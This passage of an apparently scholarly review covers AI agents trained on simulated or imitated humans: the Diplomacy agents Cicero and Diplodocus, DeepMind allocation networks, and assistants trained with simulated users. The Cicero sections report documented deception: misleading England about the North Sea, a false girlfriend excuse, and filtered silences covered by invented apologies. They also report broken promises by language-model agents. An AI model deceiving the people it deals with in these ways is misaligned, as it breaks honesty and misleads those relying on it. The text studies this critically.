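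The researchers tested two versions of Diplodocus, along with DORA and an agent called BRBot that had trained against pure imitations of people. Sixty-two people played 200 games, each with six humans and one agent, and each agent played 50 of them. The players knew an agent was present but not which player it was, and they earned an hourly wage, which removed a motive to collude. The two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27 and 26 per cent and ranked first and third among the 43 participants with at least five games. BRBot averaged 23 per cent and ranked sixth, and DORA averaged 13 per cent and ranked 32nd. Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus beats the best humans, but the gap between Diplodocus and DORA is hard to attribute to luck.

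Three expert players also reviewed games without knowing which agent was which. One said that DORA did not seem to "account for vindictiveness", and in one game it kept expecting Russia not to attack. The self-trained proposer makes a similar mistake. Both agents expect others to act in their own interest and are unprepared for someone who would rather punish them. All three experts most wanted to work with a version of Diplodocus, but they disagreed about which one, and one expert thought the more human-like version was "very much in it for itself".

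### Cicero's conversations

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, which played the full game, including conversation. Cicero combined a language model with a planner. The language model was trained on about 12.9 million messages from 40,408 human games. The planner predicted what each player would do, given the board and the conversation so far, and chose Cicero's orders. It then passed the language model an "intent", which listed the orders planned for Cicero and those desired from the other player, and the language model wrote a message to match.

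Cicero's planner learned to estimate how good a position was through self-play with a human anchor. Those practice games contained no conversation, because simulating it would have taken too much computation. Cicero therefore got a great deal of simulated practice at moving armies, but it learned to negotiate in words only from records of people.

Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league between August and October 2022, with five minutes of negotiation per turn. Its average score was 25.8 per cent, compared with 12.4 per cent for its 82 opponents. This comparison slightly overstates Cicero's advantage, because the seven players' scores in a game add up to 100 per cent, so a high score for one lowers the average of the other six. Cicero scored 1.8 times an equal share, which would be 14.3 per cent. It ranked in the top tenth of those who played more than one game.

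The conversation may have contributed little to these results. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 180 games among copies of Cicero in which three of the seven could send messages. A copy using the best form of communication gained about 0.2 more supply centres than one sending random messages, and the true effect could easily be zero. Playing France instead of Russia gained it 2.8. Cicero also won 20 of a further 24 games with people. It filled 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if it had been only as good as the human players. But when Cicero suggested a move that a person had not been planning, the person adopted it only 10.9 per cent of the time, compared with 21.1 per cent when another human suggested it.

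### What Cicero's designers did about honesty

Cicero's designers wanted its messages to match its moves, partly so that allies could coordinate with it. They took several steps:

1. They needed a model to label each human message with the moves it implied, and lies would have confused that model. So they estimated how likely each turn was to provoke a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn", and removed the worst 5 per cent from its training data.
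2. During play, the planner gave the language model the orders that Cicero really intended for the current turn.
3. A filter removed messages that made the intended orders seem less likely. In a test it caught 65 per cent of the messages that contradicted Cicero's intent.
4. Another filter removed messages that would lower Cicero's expected score, for instance by warning a player of an attack.

Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that Cicero was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", but acknowledged that it sometimes contradicted its own plans. The safeguards also had gaps. Cicero revised its plan after every message it sent or received, so it could make a promise that matched its plan and then change the plan a minute later. Its intents for future turns came from a model that imitated people, not from the planner, so a promise about next year did not reflect a planned move.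 The intents covered only moves, so they did not prevent false statements about other things. When a technical fault took Cicero offline for ten minutes, it told another player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) report that example and a more serious one. Playing France, Cicero agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea. It then promised England protection if anyone invaded the North Sea and, once England believed this, told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception and contrast it with a developer's assurance that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab" its allies. The order of the messages supports them, since Cicero made the plan with Germany before it reassured England. It is less clear that Cicero planned this over several turns, because its planner considered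 conversation only in terms of the current turn's moves. Either way, Cicero misled England's player, and Park and colleagues' definition of deception requires only a regular pattern of behaviour that creates false beliefs in pursuit of some aim other than the truth.

Counts of broken promises support the designers' account. Wongkamjan and colleagues used a program to compare promised moves with actual ones. It flagged 0.76 per cent of Cicero's messages to people as broken commitments, compared with 1.5 per cent of people's messages to each other. But only about half of the flagged messages really broke a commitment, and the program could not detect false offers of alliance. People also labelled their own lies, 273 in messages to Cicero and 45 in messages to other humans. Allowing for the number of messages, they lied to Cicero two to three times as often as to each other. Yet they suspected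 that 14.4 per cent of Cicero's messages were lies, compared with 7.1 per cent of one another's. They knew that bots were playing, which may have made them suspicious.

An account by Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, suggests another reason (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *AI Finds A Way*). When Cicero planned to attack someone, its language model wrote honest messages about the attack, the filter rejected them all as bad for Cicero, and Cicero went silent. If it still needed the other player afterwards, it often opened the next round by apologising for not having seen their message in time. Zijlstra presumes that Cicero picked up this excuse from human games, where players often use it after a silence. The excuse worked "surprisingly well" as long as Cicero did not repeat it to the same person.

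Such an exchange broke no promise about a move, so a count of broken commitments would not include it. According to Zijlstra, Cicero's messages were kept in line with its plans because players stop trusting anyone they catch lying, so lying works only if used sparingly. Virtue ethicists do not count truthfulness as honesty when its motive is strategic. The filter shows the difference, since it removed true statements whenever they would have hurt Cicero's position in the game.

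Zijlstra recalls a no-press game, in which players cannot exchange messages, where Diplodocus moved into one of his home regions and then seemed to make amends by repeatedly supporting his units when this served no tactical purpose. When he began to cooperate and left himself slightly exposed, Diplodocus "immediately launched a crippling attack".

### Language models in 2025 and 2026

General language models can now play the full game without special training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), the models broke 60 to 78 per cent of their promises to support another player or join an attack, but kept more of their promises to defend or stay neutral. These rates are not comparable with Cicero's because Cicero's count all messages, including the many that promise nothing. Some of the broken promises may result from poor play, since a supporting order has to match the ally's move exactly.

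*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts the messages and private diaries of language-model agents into types of behaviour, one of which it labels "Machiavellian Self-Reflection". In its example, which is milder than the label, the agent writes that it "successfully managed all other powers", meaning a truce, a non-aggression deal and some cooperation. Agents also still vary in how well they play. In *Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026), GPT-5.4, since superseded, came close to elimination in 27 per cent of its games as Austria, while an agent that accumulated reusable skills never fell below its three starting centres.

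### Fairness or a forecast of it

These agents learned from human data which of many possible equilibria people play, including what people take as a signal of friendship and what they will punish even when doing so leaves them worse off. DORA could not have learned this through self-play, because its copies held no grudges. More computing would have improved its play against those copies but would not have taught it how people play.

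But the designers used the data mainly to predict other people. When Diplodocus planned its moves, it allowed for players whose pull towards human habits was up to a thousand times stronger than its own. Cicero also kept less closely to human play than it predicted others would. This made sense for winning, but it meant that human scruples shaped the agents' predictions more than their own moves. A stronger pull would not necessarily have made Cicero more honest, since people broke their word more often than it did, by Wongkamjan and colleagues' count.

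Removing the responder's right to refuse would show whether a proposer in the ultimatum game values fairness or only predicts that responders will demand it. With that right in place, a proposer that maximises its own units and has an accurate model of human responders will offer about 40 or 50. Without it, the game becomes what economists call the dictator game, and the same proposer will offer nothing, whereas people still give some of the money away. The final turn would be a similar test for Cicero, because its league games ended on a fixed date and a betrayed ally could no longer retaliate. If Cicero kept its promises until then and broke them more often at the end, its honesty depended on the threat of retaliation.

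A good forecast can also help the person on the other side. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses Cicero's own estimates of who gains from a proposal to flag proposals that are likely to be deceptive. Whether a model of human bargaining protects or exploits people depends on what its owner rewards, and fitting the model more closely to human data doesn't change that. A bargaining agent trained only to maximize its own units would still accept an offer of 1 as a responder, no matter how well it had learned that people refuse such offers.

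## Allocation rules trained on virtual players and tested on real groups

Diplodocus and Cicero used models of human players to win a larger share for themselves. Researchers at DeepMind have used similar models to train networks that receive no share and only decide how a group of people divides its money or forms connections. They then tested the networks on thousands of new participants, and what the networks had learned from simulated people mostly worked with real people.

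### Dividing a common fund by vote

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) used an investment game for four players. One player receives 10 coins in each of ten rounds, and the other three receive equal amounts, between 2 and 10 coins each. Every round, each player privately decides how many coins to put into a common fund, which grows by 60 per cent before a referee divides it among the four.

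Suppose that the richer player has 10 coins and the others have 4, and that they put in 5, 4, 2 and 0. The 11 coins grow to 17.6. Three simple rules would divide them as follows:

| Player | Coins received | Coins put in | Equal division | Libertarian | Liberal egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 4.4 | 8.0 | 4.4 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4.4 | 6.4 | 8.8 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| D | 4 | 0 | 4.4 | 0 | 0 |

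The libertarian rule pays people according to the number of coins they put in, and the liberal egalitarian rule according to the fraction of their coins they put in. Equal division returns only 0.4 of each coin to the person who contributed it, so each player does better by leaving the contributing to others. In a first experiment with 756 people, contributions under equal division fell from round to round. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, Player A puts in 5 of 10 coins and gets 4.4 back, so A would have done better to keep all 10. Rich players in the experiment did contribute less under this rule when the others were poorer.

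To search for a better rule, the team fitted virtual players to about 4,000 sets of data from pilot games. Each virtual player is a network with a memory that predicts how many coins a person will put in next, given what all four players have given and received so far. The virtual players also had to vote between rules. In the pilots, the best predictor of people's votes was their payout relative to their endowment (the coins they received each round), so the team used this formula for the probability of voting for rule A over rule B:

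p(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.4(a − b)))

Here a and b are the player's payouts from the fund under the two rules, each divided by the player's endowment and summed over the ten rounds. If a exceeds b by 1, the player votes for A about 80 per cent of the time. Moving a coin from a player endowed with 10 to a player endowed with 4 lowers the first player's sum by 0.1 and raises the second's by 0.25, so the formula itself pushed the network somewhat towards redistribution.

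The network then learned a rule that would win as many of these votes as possible against the liberal egalitarian rule. It made 10,000 adjustments, each based on 1,024 simulated games. Those ten million games would take roughly a century at the pace of the human groups.

Finally, new participants played one game under the learned rule and one under a rival rule, then voted for the one they wanted for a last set of paid rounds. Each rule's chance of being chosen equalled its share of the group's votes, so nobody could gain by voting strategically.

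| Rival | Voters | Share for the learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 776 | 66% |
| Libertarian rule | 740 | 61% |
| Liberal egalitarian rule | 1,744 | 55% |
| Rule trained on self-interested players | 736 | 57% |
| Human referees | 244 | 62% |

The learned rule pays people roughly according to the fraction of their coins they put in, but pays almost nothing to anyone who puts in less than about half. Its lead over the liberal egalitarian rule came mainly from groups with equal endowments, where it won 64.5 per cent of the votes. Under the most unequal endowments it won 47.4 per cent, which is not reliably different from an even split. In that condition, training in simulation did not produce a rule that people preferred to one already known in political philosophy.

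The most informative comparison for simulated experience is with self-interested players. Koster and colleagues trained a second network the same way, but its simulated players maximised their own earnings instead of imitating people. When endowments were unequal, its rule paid mainly the three poorer players, who held three of the four votes. With real groups, the rich player soon stopped contributing and everyone had less to share. When endowments were equal, the two learned rules did about equally well, so human data mattered most where people had something to resent, as in the ultimatum game.

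The human referees were 61 earlier players who earned £2 for each vote. They were more reluctant than the network to pay a rich player very little, and they gave too little to poor players who had contributed generously. They had practised winning votes in this game for only about an hour, so their defeat is weak evidence that the network understood fairness better than they did. Koster and colleagues still consider them a strong comparison because they had a lifetime of experience with fair and unfair sharing.

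### Sharing a pool that can run dry

In the investment game, the fund started afresh every round, so a bad round did no lasting damage. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, by Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), describes a game in which a bad round leaves less for later rounds. A pool starts with 200 units. Each round, a manager allocates units to four players, who keep some and return the rest. Returned units grow by 40 per cent, but the pool can never hold more than 200, and the game ends if it empties. If the manager hands out the whole pool, the players must return 1/1.4 of it, or about 71 per cent, to keep it level.

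When the pool was shared equally, only 5 per cent of human groups kept it going for all 40 rounds. When each player's share was proportional to what that player had just returned, 60 per cent did, but never with all four players still taking part. A player who returned nothing in one round received nothing in the next, and so had nothing to return from then on.

The researchers fitted virtual players to 537 human games and trained a network to maximise the total that the virtual players kept. At about 25 minutes a game, the human data amount to about nine days of play. Training ran for 500,000 updates in batches of 256, or about 6,000 years of play at the same pace if each batch held 256 full games. All that the network could learn about people during training came from the 537 human games.

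Training on virtual players was enough for the manager to work well with real groups in this game. In the first test, which divided 160 new groups among four rules, players under the learned manager kept about two and a half times as much in total as players under the proportional rule. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same, was just over 0.2 under the learned manager and just under 0.4 under the proportional rule. With the learned manager, the pool lasted in 65 per cent of games, and all four players were still active in just over half of those.

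The learned manager shared more equally when the pool was full and favoured reliable players when it was low. It typically cut off players who kept everything for one to five rounds, then drew them back with a generous offer. The researchers condensed this into a formula that mixes the two simple rules, with the weight on equal shares set to

w = (R/200)²²

where R is the size of the pool. With 180 units in the pool, w is only about 0.1, and it reaches 0.8 at 198 units, so the rule is close to proportional until the pool is almost full. The virtual players predicted that this formula would do about as well as the network, and with real groups it did. They had not trained on any games played under it, although their data included many fixed mixtures of the same two rules.

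The team later retrained the network on 990 games. It then raised real groups' total earnings, the goal its designers had chosen, more than the formula did, but the earnings were less equal. Players clearly preferred the formula. They rated it fairer and easier to understand, and said they would rather play with it again. Part of that preference may come from the instructions, which explained how the formula worked but gave only the network's aim.

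### Moving defectors among cooperators

In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) trained a planner that recommends changes to the links in a network of sixteen people and does not handle money. Each round, a player either cooperates, which costs 0.05 per neighbour and gives each neighbour 0.1, or defects, which costs nothing. The planner then recommends links to make or break, and the players can refuse.

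The simulated people were simple. Each had a fixed disposition to cooperate, and a formula combined it with the number of neighbours and how many of them had cooperated. The researchers fitted the formula to games that people had played under three comparison planners, and trained their own planner for up to 50 million simulated rounds. On average, 69.5 per cent of real players cooperated at the start. By the fifteenth and last round, the figures were:

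| Planner | Groups | Cooperating at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No changes to the network | 11 | 42.8% |
| Random recommendations | 13 | 57.0% |
| Separating cooperators from defectors | 11 | 61.2% |
| Learned planner | 13 | 77.7% |

Earlier researchers had tried to protect cooperators by isolating defectors. The learned planner instead broke links between defectors and moved them into small neighbourhoods almost entirely of cooperators. Defectors never earned less on average than cooperators, so people were not cooperating simply because it earned them more. McKee and colleagues suggest that a sense of fairness and a wish to conform played a part.

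To test whether the planner's lenient recommendations were enough to explain its success, the researchers wrote a simple rule that copied them. If a cooperator and a defector were linked, the rule recommended breaking the link with a probability of 4.8 per cent in the first round and 72.2 per cent in the last. In 14 new groups, the rule worked about as well as the planner. Two other planners created about as many links or more but were not as lenient towards defectors, and cooperation fell under both.

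### Why the results carried over

In these games, a virtual player only has to predict a number of coins or a choice between two actions, and a few hundred or thousand games contain many examples of each. A whole game also fits into half an hour, so every training run could include all the consequences that counted, and the players didn't have to deal with one another afterwards.

The human data also came from the same game. In *Deep mechanism design*, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) contrast this use of human data with the AI Economist, a network that set taxes for simulated workers without any. It set marginal rates above 50 per cent at every income, much higher than most governments would consider, and up to 80 per cent for low earners, which they think unlikely to be politically acceptable.

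General knowledge of human behaviour is not yet a good substitute. In *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had language models play public-goods games, which are closely related to the investment game, under rules that had not appeared in their human data. They scored how well the results matched real groups, with 0 for an uninformed guess and 100 for a second sample of people. Without descriptions of the people they were simulating, the models scored −1.0. The score rose to 65.5 when each simulated player received a profile of how sharply a person cuts contributions after others behave badly. Those profiles came from earlier human games of the same kind. Profiles from a different kind of game helped unevenly and sometimes made the predictions worse.

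People also set the standard of success. In the investment game it came from votes, and in the pool game the researchers chose group earnings. The votes were not quite judgments of fairness, since the best predictor of a vote was how much the voter had received. The DeepMind teams tested every rule on people who had played no part in training. Without that test, the rule that neglected rich players might have seemed successful.

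### Rules outside the data

A new rule changes how people behave, so virtual players fitted to games under old rules may mispredict that behavior when the network finds an original rule. Tacchetti and colleagues call this a paradox, because designers need good models of people to find a rule, but need the rule to collect the data for those models. They acknowledge that such models can perform quite poorly outside the range of their data.

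Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022), in *HCMD-zero*, address this problem by alternating between human play and simulation. They began with a random rule, recorded people playing under it, fitted virtual players, improved the rule a little, and recruited new people to play under the improved version. After seven rounds and 1,656 participants, the rule won 54.3 per cent of votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The method needed about a quarter as many human games as the original study. The problem did arise, since virtual players fitted to early rounds predicted later rounds less and less accurately.

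This is a good answer for a game with small stakes, but it requires testing unfinished rules on real people. Balaguer and colleagues say that the method suits only settings where such exploration is safe. That excludes the rare and terrible situations that Berberich and Diepold most wanted to simulate.

### Majorities and minorities

A rule that maximises votes can sacrifice a minority. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that the disadvantaged were the majority in their game and that designers could add protections to the objective, much as laws protect minorities. The first reply is specific to the game. The rich player there had the power to stop contributing, so neglecting that player left everyone worse off. Someone too ill to contribute would lack that power and would receive almost nothing under the learned rule.

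In *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022) object to the word "democratic". They argue that democracy also involves leadership, organised groups and deliberation, in which people may change their minds, whereas the network takes existing preferences as given. Tacchetti and colleagues largely concede the point. The original study describes its method as a research tool and rejects the idea of an "AI government".

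### Rules for others

None of these networks could keep any coins for itself. The investment-game network could not gain by cheating a player, and it had no memory, so it could not hold a grudge or keep a promise. Its training therefore never tested how it would treat people when it could gain by treating them badly.

The networks learned how groups respond to rules, and much of what they learned fits into a sentence or a short formula that a human manager could apply. This is an advantage for improving institutions, and the researchers claim no more than that. But a manager that took a cut of the pool could use the same virtual players to learn how large a cut people would tolerate. Tacchetti and colleagues mention that other researchers have already used a similar cycle of recording, imitating and retraining to build an adversary that undermines people's choices in a simple decision task.

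## Assistants trained on simulated users

The virtual players in the allocation games made only simple choices, but chatbot users can type anything, so a program that simulates them has to write whole messages. Language models can do this, and developers now use them to simulate users in training conversations, mostly to make assistants more helpful.

### How the training works

A typical training conversation runs as follows:

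1. The designers give the simulator an intent, such as getting help to turn a website into a PDF. The simulator, a language model, writes the user's opening message.
2. The assistant replies. It receives the messages but not the intent.
3. The simulator takes in the reply and either writes the next message or ends the conversation.
4. A judge, also a language model, scores the conversation in the light of the intent. Training then makes the replies in high-scoring conversations more likely.

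The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) classifies user simulators as "text world models", programs that predict in words what will follow an action. The simulator produces the user's next message, just as Dota produced the next frame.

The simplest simulator is a general language model instructed to role-play a user. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) instructed its simulator to be vague at first, as people are when they want to save effort, and to make occasional mistakes, such as typing "climate chnge". Such a role-player needs no records of real users, but it can imitate an impatient customer only because it learned from enormous amounts of text that people wrote. But its developers then trained it to be a helpful assistant, which explains itself clearly and doesn't lose its temper.

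The alternative is to train the simulator on real conversations, so that it predicts the user's messages instead of the assistant's. Li and colleagues mention a team that did this with 384,000 existing conversations.

### An experiment that varied only the simulator

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant on different simulators, using the same judges and learning algorithm. In the main comparison, all the simulators started from the same language model. A basic role-player wrote every user message, following a prompt from Wu and colleagues. Another role-player took over after a real user's opening message. A third did the same but also played a randomly chosen personality, such as an impatient user or a careless typist. The fitted simulator, trained on about 269,000 conversations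 from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT models, also took over after a real opening message.

Conversations lasted at most five exchanges. In each round of training, the assistant held five conversations from each of 64 starting points, and two judges scored every conversation from 0 to 10. Training favoured the replies in conversations that scored above the average for their starting point.

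The researchers then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing. Each person worked with two unnamed assistants side by side for at least five turns and chose the reply they thought was better in each turn. The assistant trained on the basic role-player won 50.6 per cent of comparisons with the untrained assistant, indistinguishable from an even split. The assistant trained on the fitted simulator won 58.1 per cent against the untrained assistant (95 per cent confidence interval 54.3 to 61.8) and 57.3 per cent against the one trained on the role-player.

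Practice with the role-player raised the judges' average score for conversations with it from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but brought no detectable benefit in conversations with people.

The user study does not isolate the effect of fitting, however. The fitted simulator had real opening messages to start from and the basic role-player did not, and people never tried the assistants trained on the other two role-players. Suh and colleagues did compare all of them on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations that break off before the last reply. Each assistant wrote the missing reply, and three new judges checked it against a list of about eleven requirements. The table gives each trained assistant's win rate against the untrained one, with ties counting as half a win:

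| Simulator used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Basic role-player | 55.4% |
| Role-player with real openings | 59.9% |
| Role-player with real openings and personalities | 61.3% |
| The same, on a newer model of equal size | 60.0% |
| The same, on a newer model more than twice the size | 63.3% |
| Fitted simulator, half size | 67.9% |
| Fitted simulator | 68.4% |
| Fitted simulator, more than twice the size | 75.0% |

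Real openings helped, but they account for only about a third of the gap between the basic role-player and the fitted simulator. Enlarging the role-player made no clear difference. A stronger model presumably writes more fluent messages, but the role-player did not lack fluency. Enlarging the fitted simulator did help, though the evidence comes from a single increase in size. The assistants trained on the two smaller fitted simulators were about equal, and the one trained on the largest was clearly better. Even the smallest fitted simulator improved its assistant more than the largest role-player did.

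The fitted simulator's advantage over the basic role-player was greatest in creative writing, role-play and editing, but it was not significant in mathematics or programming. Practice with realistic users seems to have changed how the assistant dealt with people, with little effect on its problem-solving. One participant wrote that the assistant's reply "feels more personal and natural".

Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant without a simulator, by giving it real WildChat conversations up to some point and scoring only its next reply. On WildBench it tied with the assistant trained on the fitted simulator, so much of the benefit may come from reading what real users write, and less from practising whole conversations in which earlier replies have consequences. But WildBench favours the assistant trained without a simulator, because completing a real conversation is exactly what it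 had practised. In simulated conversations it scored 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100 lower than the other assistant, and nobody tested it with people.

### Swapping the simulated users

Researchers who worked on Overcooked exposed arbitrary conventions by pairing agents from separate training runs. Suh and colleagues did something similar by pairing each assistant with simulators it had not trained on. The last row of the table uses a second fitted simulator, based on later conversations with newer ChatGPT models, that none of the assistants had met. Scores are out of 100:

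| Simulated user in the test | Untrained | Trained on basic role-player | Trained on role-player with personalities | Trained on fitted simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-player with personalities | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fitted simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fitted simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

Some simulated users are harder to please than others, so only scores in the same row are comparable. With the basic role-player, the three trained assistants scored nearly the same. With the second fitted simulator, the assistant trained on the basic role-player scored almost ten points lower than the one trained on the fitted simulator. A developer who tested only with the simulator used in training would have missed this difference.

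Suh and colleagues suggest that this test could substitute for trials with people. It ranks the assistants correctly but overstates their gains. The assistant trained on the basic role-player beat the untrained one by 12 points with either fitted simulator, yet people liked the two equally. The test used the same judges as the training, so the assistant may have learned to write replies that those judges score highly but people don't particularly want.

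### "Easy mode"

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how simulated users differ from people. They used 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test in which an agent deals with customers of an airline or an online shop. In their study, 451 people played the customers, and so did 31 language models, with the same agent on the other side. These are some of the differences between people and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model:

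| Customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite word, such as "please" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Propose a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also tend to give too much information and phrase it too neatly. When the agent in one task asked for a name, a postcode and an order number, the human customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and later wasn't sure which order it was. GPT-4o, playing the customer, answered in full sentences, said it did not remember the order number, and thanked the agent at the end. It finished in three turns, while the person needed eight.

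Zhou and colleagues call this "easy mode" because it removes what makes customer service hard, such as missing details and customers who lose patience when the agent makes a mistake. The agent completed 63.6 per cent of tasks with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulated customers. An agent that trains on such customers gets little practice at working out what somebody wants or recovering from its mistakes.

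The researchers combined their measurements into an index, from 0 to 100, of how closely simulated customers match people. It averages four measures of how customers behave, one of how often the agent succeeds, and one of how customers rate it afterwards. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. In a small trial, the researchers told a model to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did, and its score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

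Four of the 31 simulators were models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or human characters, and they scored only 46.9 to 67.2. This may not contradict Suh and colleagues, because none of the four had trained on the airline or shop customers in this test. One, fitted to WildChat, sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent. The agent also succeeded less often with these four than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' limited ability to follow instructions for complex role-play rather than to greater realism. Fitted simulators, like the virtual players in the allocation games, are most trustworthy in the situations their data came from.

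Simulated customers also rated the agent too generously. On a three-point scale for how human the agent seemed, GPT-5.1's ratings averaged more than a point higher than people's. τ-bench's automatic score, which checks whether the shop's or airline's records end up as expected, also differed from people's judgments. People judged the agent successful in 70.6 per cent of the conversations that failed this check.

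### A role-player that did help

CollabLLM is the best evidence in favour of role-playing simulators. Wu and colleagues wanted an assistant that would ask what the user had in mind instead of guessing. A judge that scores each reply by itself discourages this, because a question looks less helpful than a finished draft. They therefore continued each conversation for up to two more turns, with GPT-4o-mini as the user, and scored the reply by where the conversation led:

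R = S − min(λn, 1) + J

S measures success at the task, for instance how closely a finished document matches the one the user was supposed to want. The penalty is λ for each of the n tokens (short pieces of text) that the user has to read and write, up to a maximum of 1. J is a judge's score for how engaging the assistant was. R was averaged over three simulated continuations of each reply, so the assistant could get credit for asking a question that was followed by a better draft.

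In a study of 201 people writing documents with an assistant, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6 per cent and cut the time spent by 10.4 per cent. One participant praised it for "making you think of things you never thought of". In a separate test, CollabLLM asked a clarifying question in 53 per cent of ambiguous cases, compared with 16 per cent before training. But it also asked more often in unambiguous cases, where its accuracy fell from 90 to 72 per cent.

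Suh and colleagues' basic role-player used almost the same prompt, but training with it did not improve how the assistant did with people. The most likely reason for the difference is the reward. Wu and colleagues' simulated user had a finished document to aim for, and the assistant was rewarded for reaching it with little effort from the user. Even an unrealistic user could therefore show the assistant that a timely question raises its reward. Suh and colleagues' judges gave only a general score for helpfulness. This explanation is untested, because the studies also used different assistants, and Wu and colleagues' participants each rated one assistant instead of comparing two. If this explanation is right, role-players can teach a specific habit that the designers already know how to score, but are poor at teaching what real users are like.

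### More realistic simulated users

Since the spring of 2026, several groups have tried to build better simulators. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, reward a simulator when a judge cannot tell its message from one the real user might have written. This worked better than rewarding it for matching the user's actual message, which makes sense because a person could have said many things. For broader testing, *OdysSim* (2026) combines 23 benchmarks of human-like behaviour, and *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) has ten tasks, including one in which the model must pick the wrong answer that a student with a given misconception would choose.

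Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, trained a simulator on conversations whose human participants had also reported what they were thinking. They then rewarded it for acting out 13 kinds of awkward behaviour, such as gradually changing the requirements or refusing to clarify a request. Agents that practised with this simulator averaged 29.5 across eight sets of tasks, compared with 26.1 for agents that practised with GPT-5.5. The first group did better with all nine simulated users in the test, none of which had been used in training. The test involved no people, and Suh and colleagues' results show that simulated users can be very misleading about the size of a gain.

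Phan and colleagues also report that "easy mode" persists with recent models. In their tests on τ-bench, an agent succeeded 82 to 84 per cent of the time when leading general models played the customer, and 63.6 per cent of the time with people. But Zhou and colleagues measured the same 63.6 per cent with people using an older agent, so part of the gap may come from a better agent rather than easier customers.

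Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, found the same pattern with model size as Suh and colleagues did. They scored how closely simulated messages resembled real ones in features such as vocabulary and grammar, with 1 as a perfect match. As the underlying model grew from 4 to 27 billion parameters, the score for role-players fell from 0.59 to 0.51, while the score for simulators fitted to WildChat rose from 0.75 to 0.86.

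Naous and colleagues also trained a simulator to write the user's private reaction before each message, including a satisfaction rating from 1 to 5. An assistant can learn directly from these ratings, without a separate judge. This looks like a step towards the feedback that moral learning needs, in which the person affected by an act responds to it, although users did not supply the reactions in the training data. Another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, inferred them from the logs.

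### What simulated conversation costs

Suh and colleagues published enough figures for a rough estimate of how much conversation this kind of training can produce. One run had about 300 rounds of 320 conversations and took three days on eight GPUs, or about 600 GPU-hours. Participants in their study typically spent 78 seconds writing a message and 128 seconds comparing the replies. If an average simulated conversation has three such turns, a person would need about ten minutes for it:

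320 × 300 = 96,000 conversations

96,000 × 10 minutes = 16,000 hours ≈ 1.8 years

1.8 years ÷ 3 days ≈ 0.6 years a day

A single machine therefore produced about seven months of round-the-clock conversation each day. If every conversation ran to five turns, the figure would be about a year. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, the run would cost $1,200, or a little over a cent per conversation and about $650 per conversation-year. Matching OpenAI Five's average of 250 years a day would take about 400 of these machines and cost roughly $160,000 a day. As with Dota, the speed-up comes from running many simulations in parallel. Each round of 320 conversations took about 14 minutes, including judging and learning.

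Suh and colleagues paid their participants $15 an hour. At that rate, the same 16,000 hours would cost $240,000, or 200 times as much. The estimate is for a small assistant, and a leading model would cost far more to train. But Naous and colleagues cut the computing for a run by more than half when they dropped the separate judge. Fitting the simulator added only 120 GPU-hours, or $240 at $2 each, because the human conversations already existed.

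### Helpfulness and moral conduct

This case is the closest so far to everyday dealings with people, and it gives some support to the premises about learning social skill and carrying it over to real people. The 58 per cent preference is modest, but the people who expressed it were writing something of their own choosing, and the assistant had practised only with a program. An assistant's gain seems to depend on how well the simulator reflects what people actually write.

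The training has much less to do with moral conduct. Suh and colleagues told their judges to consider whether a reply met the user's intent, was useful and was clear. The criteria did not include honesty or harm to anyone else. The same criteria guided participants when they chose between replies. One of their tasks was to write a personal statement, and a draft that invented a year of volunteering for the applicant might well have been more useful than an honest one.

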